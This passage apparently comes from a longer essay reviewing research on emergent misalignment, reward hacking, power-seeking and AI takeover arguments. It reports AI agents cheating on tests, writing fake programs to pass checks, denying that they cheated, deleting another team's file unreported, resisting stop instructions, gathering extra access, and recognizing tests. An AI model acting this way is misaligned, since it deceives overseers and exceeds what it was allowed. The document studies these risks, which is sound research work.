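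Domingues and colleagues designed a stricter test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen data sets and left out any test item on the same subject as the training. For twelve of the data sets, they also trained comparison models on the same requests with good answers. The comparison models hardly changed, so the bad answers, not the extra training itself, made the difference. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. The team trained each model on each data set only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

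In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effect reaches. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's average internal activity for the training requests as a list of numbers. They then calculated how far the activity for each of 822 test requests lay from that average. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

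Answers were more evil when the request was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. In the original models, it was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests, which smooths out much of the variation, so distance probably predicts the evilness of a single answer less well.

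Distance in this sense depends on format as well as topic. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the training data in a different format while keeping the content. For example, they turned a conversation containing bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice. Changing the format reduced the share of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Similarly, as discussed earlier, a heuristic fits a pattern of information rather than a subject such as German cities.

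The effect can also depend on details that nobody meant to vary. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the models' apparent quick recovery from misalignment after a few good examples came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again several times.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate from human writing. Others point to the intentions that the examples imply, or to features of the training process that make a broad change easier to learn than a narrow one. Li and colleagues argue against the first explanation. When they told a model to act as an evil character, its answers were no less evil far from the training data. They also found that the internal changes that go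 with misalignment were similar after training on medical advice and on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical in direction), but unrelated after training on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04).

This is good evidence against a single switch that turns a model evil everywhere, but the model could still be adopting a character more readily in familiar contexts. Domingues and colleagues add that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

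### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples themselves. A model can also acquire a bad habit through reward if it finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a program might end early in a way that the automatic check records as a success. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model texts that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. The Decoder reported that it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. In one test, it tried to sabotage a programming project in 12% of attempts.

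MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on programming tasks. The good behavior stayed close to situations like those in which the model had practiced it, even though the cheating had spread well beyond the tests where the model learned it.

The spread also depended on how the model's instructions described cheating. When the training instructions described it as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. In a related result from Anthropic, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating did not learn to cheat if the cheating was requested in the training prompts. Training on the educational version of the insecure code had a similar effect. In all of these cases, a harmful act had much less effect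 on the model's behavior elsewhere when somebody had asked for it.

The texts about cheating may also have contributed to the result. In a preliminary experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discussed a model's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). MacDiarmid and colleagues also chose tasks they knew were open to cheating. Their study shows that the habit can spread, but a developer who fixed those tasks might see much less of it.

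A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to seek the approval of whatever grades its work. OpenAI compares the second possibility to an image classifier that seemed to detect disease in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that seeks approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended aim. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that the two aims would call for different behavior.

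Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The rate was 94% among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

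Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The comparison on the new problem is strong evidence that the habit carried over, because the two groups differed only in what they had seen before. But the agents were again cheating to pass a check, so the experiment does not show that they would have gone on to other kinds of misconduct, as Anthropic's model did.

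### How often released models cheat

All these researchers set out to produce or provoke bad behavior, but others test released models as they are. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

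| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models had very broad training, but one cheated almost 80 times as often as another. Even among Google's models, the highest rate was nearly eight times the lowest. We can therefore predict little about how a model will behave from the breadth of its training alone.

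An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how widely a tendency has spread. A model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The first model would have a narrow habit and the second a weak but general one, and a reader would need the results for each scenario to tell them apart.

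The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Developers can also miss a tendency before they release a model. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not foreseen misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

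### Power-seeking in system administration

Cheating to pass a test is different from power-seeking, which means gathering resources or influence. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for power-seeking by having them maintain a Linux computer, with tasks such as creating a user account or finding out which program was slowing the machine down. Each task had a simple solution that needed no extra powers, but the model could also give itself more access than it needed, collect unnecessary data or install tools for later use.

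Each model did ten tasks in a row, and Azarm and colleagues repeated this ten times under each of four sets of instructions. That made 400 tasks per model and 2,800 in all. A language model read the records and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. People then checked the flagged cases and agreed with 40 of them. After this correction, the estimated rates were as follows:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
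|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Even the highest rate may be an overestimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started the next one without being asked, guessing what it involved. Azarm and colleagues regard much of this as confusion rather than an attempt to gain power.

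Cheating was more common than power-seeking in six of the seven models. Before correction, GPT-5-mini scored an average of 0.089 for cheating and 0.008 for power-seeking. In one task, it could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. Several models also resisted some legitimate instructions to stop work, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately.

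To check that their method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to gain extra privileges and go beyond its tasks. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so missed obvious cases are unlikely to explain the low rates. A model with no cases in 400 runs may still seek power occasionally. If it did so at a rate of 0.75% and the runs were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of producing no cases. The runs were not really independent, because each model did the same ten tasks 40 times.

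The models sought power more often in longer tasks, at a rate of 8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% in tasks of five or fewer. Longer tasks offer more chances to do something unnecessary, and they were usually harder. But no task lasted more than 25 steps, and spare access or computing time usually becomes useful much later than that.

It is also unclear whether any of these models had learned a habit of seeking power. We would expect a low rate from a model with no such habit, but also from one whose habit responds to cues absent from the test. Betley and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they had chosen the cue themselves, but nobody has a list of the cues that ordinary training might have linked to seeking power.

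### Helpfulness in a shop

The good habits that developers train into models can also misfire. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's job was to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

The model lost money. It handed out discount codes to customers who asked for them, gave some goods away and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

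Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests when it ran a shop. An assistant usually does its job well by giving users what they want, but a shop's customers want low prices and its owner wants high ones. Friendly requests were as common as before, but granting them no longer helped the party the model was working for. The model apparently granted them out of habit, even though it could tell that it shouldn't.

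Other mistakes don't fit this explanation. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper who was too eager to please would have ordered the drinks at once, so this mistake looks more like a loss of competence.

In a second trial later in 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit. Anthropic still traced many of the remaining problems to the models' training to be helpful.

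People who use AI agents in their own work report similar problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents that misbehaved. A language model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and like a list of evolutionary mismatches, they don't show how common such failures are.

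### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model may also fail in different ways when it faces the same situation twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split errors into bias and variance, as in the example of the two bakers. There, variance came from learning on different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues instead gave the same model the same question at least 30 times and compared its answers. Their measure of inconsistency is

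error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 4.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

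Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

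Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics think the measure they used, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance), can't support this conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes hardly any errors but has an error-incoherence of almost 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent on this measure.

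This criticism seems right about what the measure means. A high value means that a model's remaining errors vary, but the model may still have a stable aim. A burglar who tries the door one night and the window the next has the same purpose both nights. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with a known right answer, where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing and models become more capable.

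An error can be consistent and still surprise people. Mayflies repeatedly lay their eggs on solar panels, so in these terms their error is nearly all bias, but few people would have predicted it before solar panels existed. How much a model's behavior varies between attempts is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can foresee what it will do in a new environment.

### Lessons from research on ape language

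Some researchers doubt that experiments on AI misconduct are rigorous enough to support strong conclusions. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of "scheming," in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many scientists thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

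Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks comparison conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms that suit human minds. In one study of models playing chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model may have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that a model's behaviour often seems worrying largely because the story around it is alarming. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would worry. The same wavering seems sinister when the story is about an AI system that defies its makers.

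They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they cite the work on emergent misalignment as a good example of carefully testing when a harmful behavior generalizes. The main finding of that work comes from comparing models and doesn't depend on assumptions about what a model believes or wants. Vaid's experiments, which changed only what the agents had seen, don't depend on such assumptions either. Describing a model as having an evil character is more open to the criticism, especially since Li and colleagues could predict much of the pattern without doing so.

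The criticism also applies to some of the other evidence. The agent that deleted another team's file may have been careless, and a count of how often agents cheat should exclude ordinary mistakes. Azarm and colleagues partly did this for power-seeking by having people check the flagged cases, about a fifth of which turned out to be innocent. Project Vend is mostly a collection of anecdotes about one shop. To find out whether helpfulness caused the discounts, researchers would have to run the same shop many times with models that differed only in how much assistant training they had.

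## Do power-seeking habits stay narrow or misfire? The arguments premise by premise

Someone who expects an AI system's power-seeking habits to stay confined to situations like those of training can argue as follows:

1. Advanced AI systems act on learned heuristics.
2. A learned heuristic works only in its native environment.
3. Training contains no large-scale seizing of power.
4. Therefore, advanced AI systems will not seize power on a large scale.

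Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject this narrowness objection. They trace its view of AI systems to online essays by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Alex Turner about shard theory, a research program that Turner started with Quintin Pope. A shard is a group of learned computations that led to reward in the past and become active in certain contexts. For example, a person with a doughnut shard might think about doughnuts only when passing a bakery.

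The premise that heuristics work only in their native environment is stronger than the claim in Lang's essay, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. In Lang's account, a shard also activates in new contexts that resemble the old ones, where it may no longer be useful. For instance, if trainers stopped giving reward, some systems would carry on exactly as before.

Shard theorists also expect shards that pursue goals strategically to eventually take control of the whole system. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, lists this among the theory's main theses. One participant thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, but that its assumptions will probably fail as systems become more intelligent and reflective.

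The word "works" in the argument is ambiguous. If it means that only the native environment triggers a heuristic, the premise is false, because solar panels trigger egg-laying in mayflies. If it means that the heuristic succeeds only in its native environment, an AI system might still try to seize power and fail. The conclusion would then be true but less reassuring, since failed coups also kill people.

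Large-scale power can also build up from small acts that did appear in training. Suppose a system learned to request another server whenever a job ran slowly. If 10,000 copies each do this once a week and nobody refuses, they will have 520,000 more servers after a year, even though each copy has only done what it learned in training. Somebody would probably refuse long before then, but people would have to set that limit because the habit doesn't include one.

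### Planning and useful heuristics

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two replies to the narrowness objection. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking, will also plan. They argue that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that a system without it would hardly count as AGI. A system that can plan should notice that power would be useful, whatever habits it also has.

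This reply depends partly on a definition of AGI that includes the ability to plan. But many current language models write out and compare alternatives before they act, which at least looks like planning, and developers have commercial reasons to make them better at it. Heuristics will plausibly guide advanced systems to some extent, but the narrowness objection holds only if nothing else guides them, which is much less plausible.

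In their other reply, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suppose that an AGI could not plan at all. They argue that some of its heuristics may still be dangerous, because training keeps heuristics that are useful and power is useful for most goals. They compare such a system to people, and find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, some of them out of a learned habit of using power over others to get what they want.

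This second reply establishes less, because training selects heuristics that are useful in training. A heuristic for winning budgets in simulated companies might achieve nothing at a real central bank. Turner and colleagues' result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions doesn't show otherwise, because an existing habit may be far from optimal in a new setting.

The comparison with people is more useful against the premise that heuristics work only in their native environment. Human social drives evolved among foragers, who never had the chance to rule a million people. Contrary to what the narrowness objection implies, people later built empires, because they combine old drives with learning and planning.

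Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems which rely on many context-dependent heuristics may be less prone to extreme power-seeking than people sometimes assume, though researchers have yet to confirm this in complex environments. They suggest research on AI that follows heuristics without planning, which might make a takeover less likely without making AI easier to misuse. But developers would have to give up a lot to build such systems, for the same reason that planning is likely.

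### From useful to catastrophic

A system that plans may notice that power is useful and still not take it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** power would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

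Most people pursue money, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks most people don't seek it partly because they would fail and partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that many people would take control of humanity if they safely could. Neither side offers much evidence. If only one person in a million would do it, Thorstad could still deny that such ambition is typical of intelligent agents. But there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, stopped mainly by lack of opportunity.

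A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those people want it to have, and most such differences would be harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To disempower humanity on purpose, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of doing so, or care so much about something else that it accepted the harm. This seems right for a system that weighs consequences, but a system acting on habit may do harm without weighing them.

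It is also unclear whether extreme power is much more useful than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that it generally isn't, and answer that this depends on the goal. Someone who wants to have fun tonight needs little power, but an agent that wants to maximize pleasure, with no limit on time or place, can always use more. They also doubt that an agent with a better way to reach its goal would ignore power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

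A habit can also lack a limit. The agent that learned to quickly chop down trees went on to cause deforestation, though it had no grand goal that required so much wood.

### The misfiring argument

The opposite argument starts from the same picture of learned habits:

1. Cues trigger learned habits.
2. In new settings, the cues no longer go with what made the habits useful.
3. AI systems will therefore act on habits that no longer serve their purpose.
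4. Nobody can predict what they will do as a result.
5. Therefore, AI systems will be dangerous in new settings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a version of this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the argument shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, says the worry is that AIs will have a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior in training but lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar situations or in more powerful systems.

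Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defends a milder version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks theorists too often imagine an AI model pursuing one narrow goal, when real models are "vastly more psychologically complex." They absorb many humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. Anthropic similarly compares a language model to an author or actor who can produce a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to.

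On this view, power-seeking could be part of a character. Amodei points out that some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than whatever the mastermind is trying to achieve. A model with such a character might seek power even if training had never rewarded it for doing so and it had never calculated that power would be useful.

This possibility also weakens the narrowness objection's premise that training contains no large-scale seizing of power. The practice tasks may contain none, but the training text includes many science fiction stories about AI systems that rebel. Amodei worries that models could learn from these stories how an AI system is expected to behave. A model might also take a moral idea to extremes and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players.

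Amodei does not think such outcomes are inevitable, or even probable. He argues that some of the strange behavior in AI models will be coherent and persistent, that some will be destructive, and that the combination could be catastrophic in a very capable system. This argument has a gap, because the persistent behaviors and the destructive ones might not overlap. Suppose a model has 1,000 odd tendencies, of which 100 are persistent and 50 are destructive. If the two properties are unrelated, about five tendencies should have both, but the true number could be anything from zero to 50. Developers may notice and remove the destructive tendencies, or these may survive because they are rare or well hidden.

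### From strange behavior to dangerous behavior

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may well have strange motives, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that such motives lead to disaster. Strange motives imply odd behavior in some possible situations, but disaster requires dangerous power-seeking in the situations the systems actually encounter.

For example, software that recognizes cats in photographs does not see them as people do, and changes to an image that would not fool a person can fool the software. But it still recognizes most cats in photographs unlike those it trained on, which is good enough for ordinary use.

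Similarly, suppose that one AI system is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty," an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would stop the first system from lying to gain power, schmonesty might stop the second one too. Carlsmith compares this to two people whose ideas of honesty differ in far-fetched cases but agree in nearly all ordinary ones. We can't infer that one of them will lie in an unusual situation just because their ideas differ.

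The claim that new settings break the link between cues and what made habits useful is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is true of some cues in some settings, but the argument needs a reason to expect it in the settings where a system could do great harm. Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat each case of bizarre AI behavior as evidence of danger should count the cases where training carried over well.

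None of this makes strange motives safe. Carlsmith says they make behavior harder to predict, and that relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He also says a system that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than a cat detector.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that might fill the gap. If an AI has a huge mix of preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning the AI can always satisfy it a little more by using more matter and energy. The arithmetic is plausible. If each of 100 preferences has an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 63%.

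Carlsmith replies that one ambitious preference doesn't determine what a system does overall. The system may also object strongly to the means required, want to avoid the consequences of failure, or be content with what it can get peacefully. Many people would like unlimited wealth but still obey the law. The reply is strongest when seizing power is difficult and risky. If a system could take over the world with almost no effort, even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much opportunity people will give AI systems to seize power.

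The claim that nobody can predict the behavior also needs a qualification. Once researchers knew which cue draws mayflies to solar panels, they could design panels that attracted far fewer. Researchers who had trained a language model to misbehave when its input contained a certain marker could also predict when it would misbehave. Failure is unpredictable when nobody knows the cue, or when nobody foresees where it will appear. People can look for unknown cues by experimenting on a system before they release it. Foreseeing where a cue will appear is harder, because no one could have tested mayflies on solar panels before there were any.

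Testing AI systems is also difficult because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was in a test. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was testing it. Ordinary testing is least likely to reveal a model's reliance on cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### When erratic behavior does harm

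Unpredictable behavior is not always dangerous. Taking over a company or a government usually requires many steps, most of which have to go right. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the plan about 1% of the time, compared with about 82% for an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time.

An agent whose goals keep changing is also unlikely to finish such a plan. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A consistent goal of avoiding disconnection would be more worrying, because a model could pursue it over many steps.

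But some harm takes only one step. An agent with a 1% chance of deleting something important at each step has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 steps. Hägele and colleagues expect industrial accidents of this sort. The severity depends on what the agent has access to. An erratic agent that drafts emails is mostly a nuisance, but one that controls a chemical plant could kill people without planning anything.

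The inference from unpredictable to dangerous is therefore most convincing for systems that already have a lot of power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar point by imagining that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth. The aliens could enslave or destroy humanity, and nobody can predict what they want. They might come in peace, but nobody should be comfortable about their arrival. The danger comes from the combination of their overwhelming ability and our ignorance of their goals. A system that is erratic because it lacks ability would be much less dangerous.

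### Many copies of one model

People usually make different mistakes, so others can often notice and correct them. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on this problem, which they call monoculture. When many institutions use the same model to make decisions, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

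This can make a small, consistent error matter much more than a large, random one. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a model each order bread for a different shop. Each copy orders one loaf too many on average, but its errors vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. Someone looking at a single shop would see orders that were often ten loaves too high or too low, and would hardly notice the bias. Across all the shops, the random errors mostly cancel out. The total is too high by 10,000 loaves on average, with a standard deviation of only 1,000.

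In Hägele and colleagues' terms, variance makes up 99% of the expected squared error at one shop but only 1% in the total. A model whose failures look erratic in single tests could therefore have a consistent effect on a whole economy. For example, if each copy had a slight tendency to keep spare money or access, the tendency might be invisible in any one office and still add up.

Copies can also fail at the same time. If 1,000 copies each have an independent chance of one in 1,000 of failing on a given day, about one fails per day, and people can deal with it. If they instead all fail on the same unusual date, once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but no working copies are left to help.

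Using models from different companies solves only part of the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

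Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same ranking, 75% would have got none.

These comparisons may exaggerate how much the models' shared origins matter. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree. Random guessing is a poor standard if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that people who get a question wrong choose the three wrong answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two of them answering independently will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Similarly, human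 recruiters would often reject the same applicants because some are clearly unsuitable. The evidence for agreement among models from the same company is harder to explain this way, since all the models answered the same questions.

This matters for one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope, which is that if a few copies of an AI system go wrong in a strange situation, people can call on the vast majority that still follow instructions. That would work well if the failures were independent. But Amodei doubts that AI systems can keep one another in check the way people do, because companies share many training techniques, which may fail in a correlated way, and all the systems may derive from a few base models. Carlsmith's hope is more reasonable if the failure comes from something only a few copies encounter than if it comes from a change that reaches all of them at once.

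### One habit in four situations

Suppose a system learned in simulated companies to get a larger budget by promising quick results to whoever controlled the money. It then starts work in a health ministry. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| What happens in the ministry | What has happened to the habit | Which argument this supports |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets nothing like a budget meeting and asks for no money | Nothing triggers it | Narrowness |
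| It makes promises to an official who has no say over money, and gets none | Loss of competence | Narrowness |
| It gets a large budget that it can't use, while hospitals go short | Loss of purpose | Misfiring |
| It gets a large budget and uses it to complete its assigned project | It transfers | Neither |

Loss of competence supports the narrowness objection because it usually limits how much power a system can gain. The system in the ministry, for example, does little more than waste an official's time. Loss of purpose supports the argument that habits will misfire, because the system keeps its skill at getting money.

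These links are not exact. A system that has lost its competence can do serious harm if somebody has already given it control of the hospitals' money. A system that has lost only its purpose may be quite predictable, since someone who knew that it always tried to enlarge its budget could foresee the shortage and refuse the request.

The case where a power-seeking habit transfers is easy to overlook because the system still completes its project, as it did in training. But the project's money may have come from something more important, and a system that is good at gaining power for its assigned tasks could leave other people with less control even if none of its habits ever misfired.

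### When habits and planning work together

The system in the ministry could also plan. If its usual promises failed, it could find out who controlled the budget and what that person cared about. It could then succeed even if the ministry didn't resemble a simulated company, as long as it still had an aim such as getting a larger budget and a general ability to find ways to achieve it. This greatly weakens the narrowness objection, because a system that plans can pursue a narrow habit's aim in places where the habit alone would achieve nothing.

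Planning has a more mixed effect on the argument that habits will misfire unpredictably. It can stop some misfires, as when the commuter notices her mistake and takes the right road on Tuesday. It can also make a system's results easier to predict. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. If a system reliably plans to get larger budgets, people can expect it to end up with more money even if they can't tell how. In that case, the danger may grow even as the results become easier to predict.

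Planning can cause otherwise rare misfires in habits that are supposed to restrain a system. Suppose a system's habit of rejecting dishonest plans catches 99.9% of them. If the system considers 5,000 dishonest plans while looking for the most profitable one, about five will get through, and it may well choose one of them. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor", because a planner that finds one route to a goal closed will look for the most similar route that is open. Similarly, it is easier for software to recognize cats in new photographs than to make the most catlike image possible, because searching for that image tends to turn up whatever the software gets wrong.

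Habits also affect planning, since a planner considers only some of the possible actions. A person who has never borrowed money may plan carefully to buy a house without thinking of a mortgage. Similarly, an AI system that never encountered large-scale power in its practice tasks might leave it out of its plans. This is probably the best remaining argument for the narrowness objection, but it depends on the system never getting the idea from its training text, a user or another system.

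Planning may replace many of the habits over time. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang speculates that a system that plans well for a few goals might unlearn heuristics that have become useless or harmful for getting reward. It would have fewer habits to misfire, but small differences in its remaining goals could have enormous effects on its behavior.

Goals and habits may not be so neatly separable. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. All the while, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to better stacking. The altruist starts out caring about bricks only as a means to the money, but would probably come to love a well-stacked pile and feel disgust at a bad one. If an AI system's training repeatedly rewarded it for gathering resources,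 it might likewise come to value them for themselves. It might then use its full planning ability to get more of them, even after the original reason for wanting them had gone.
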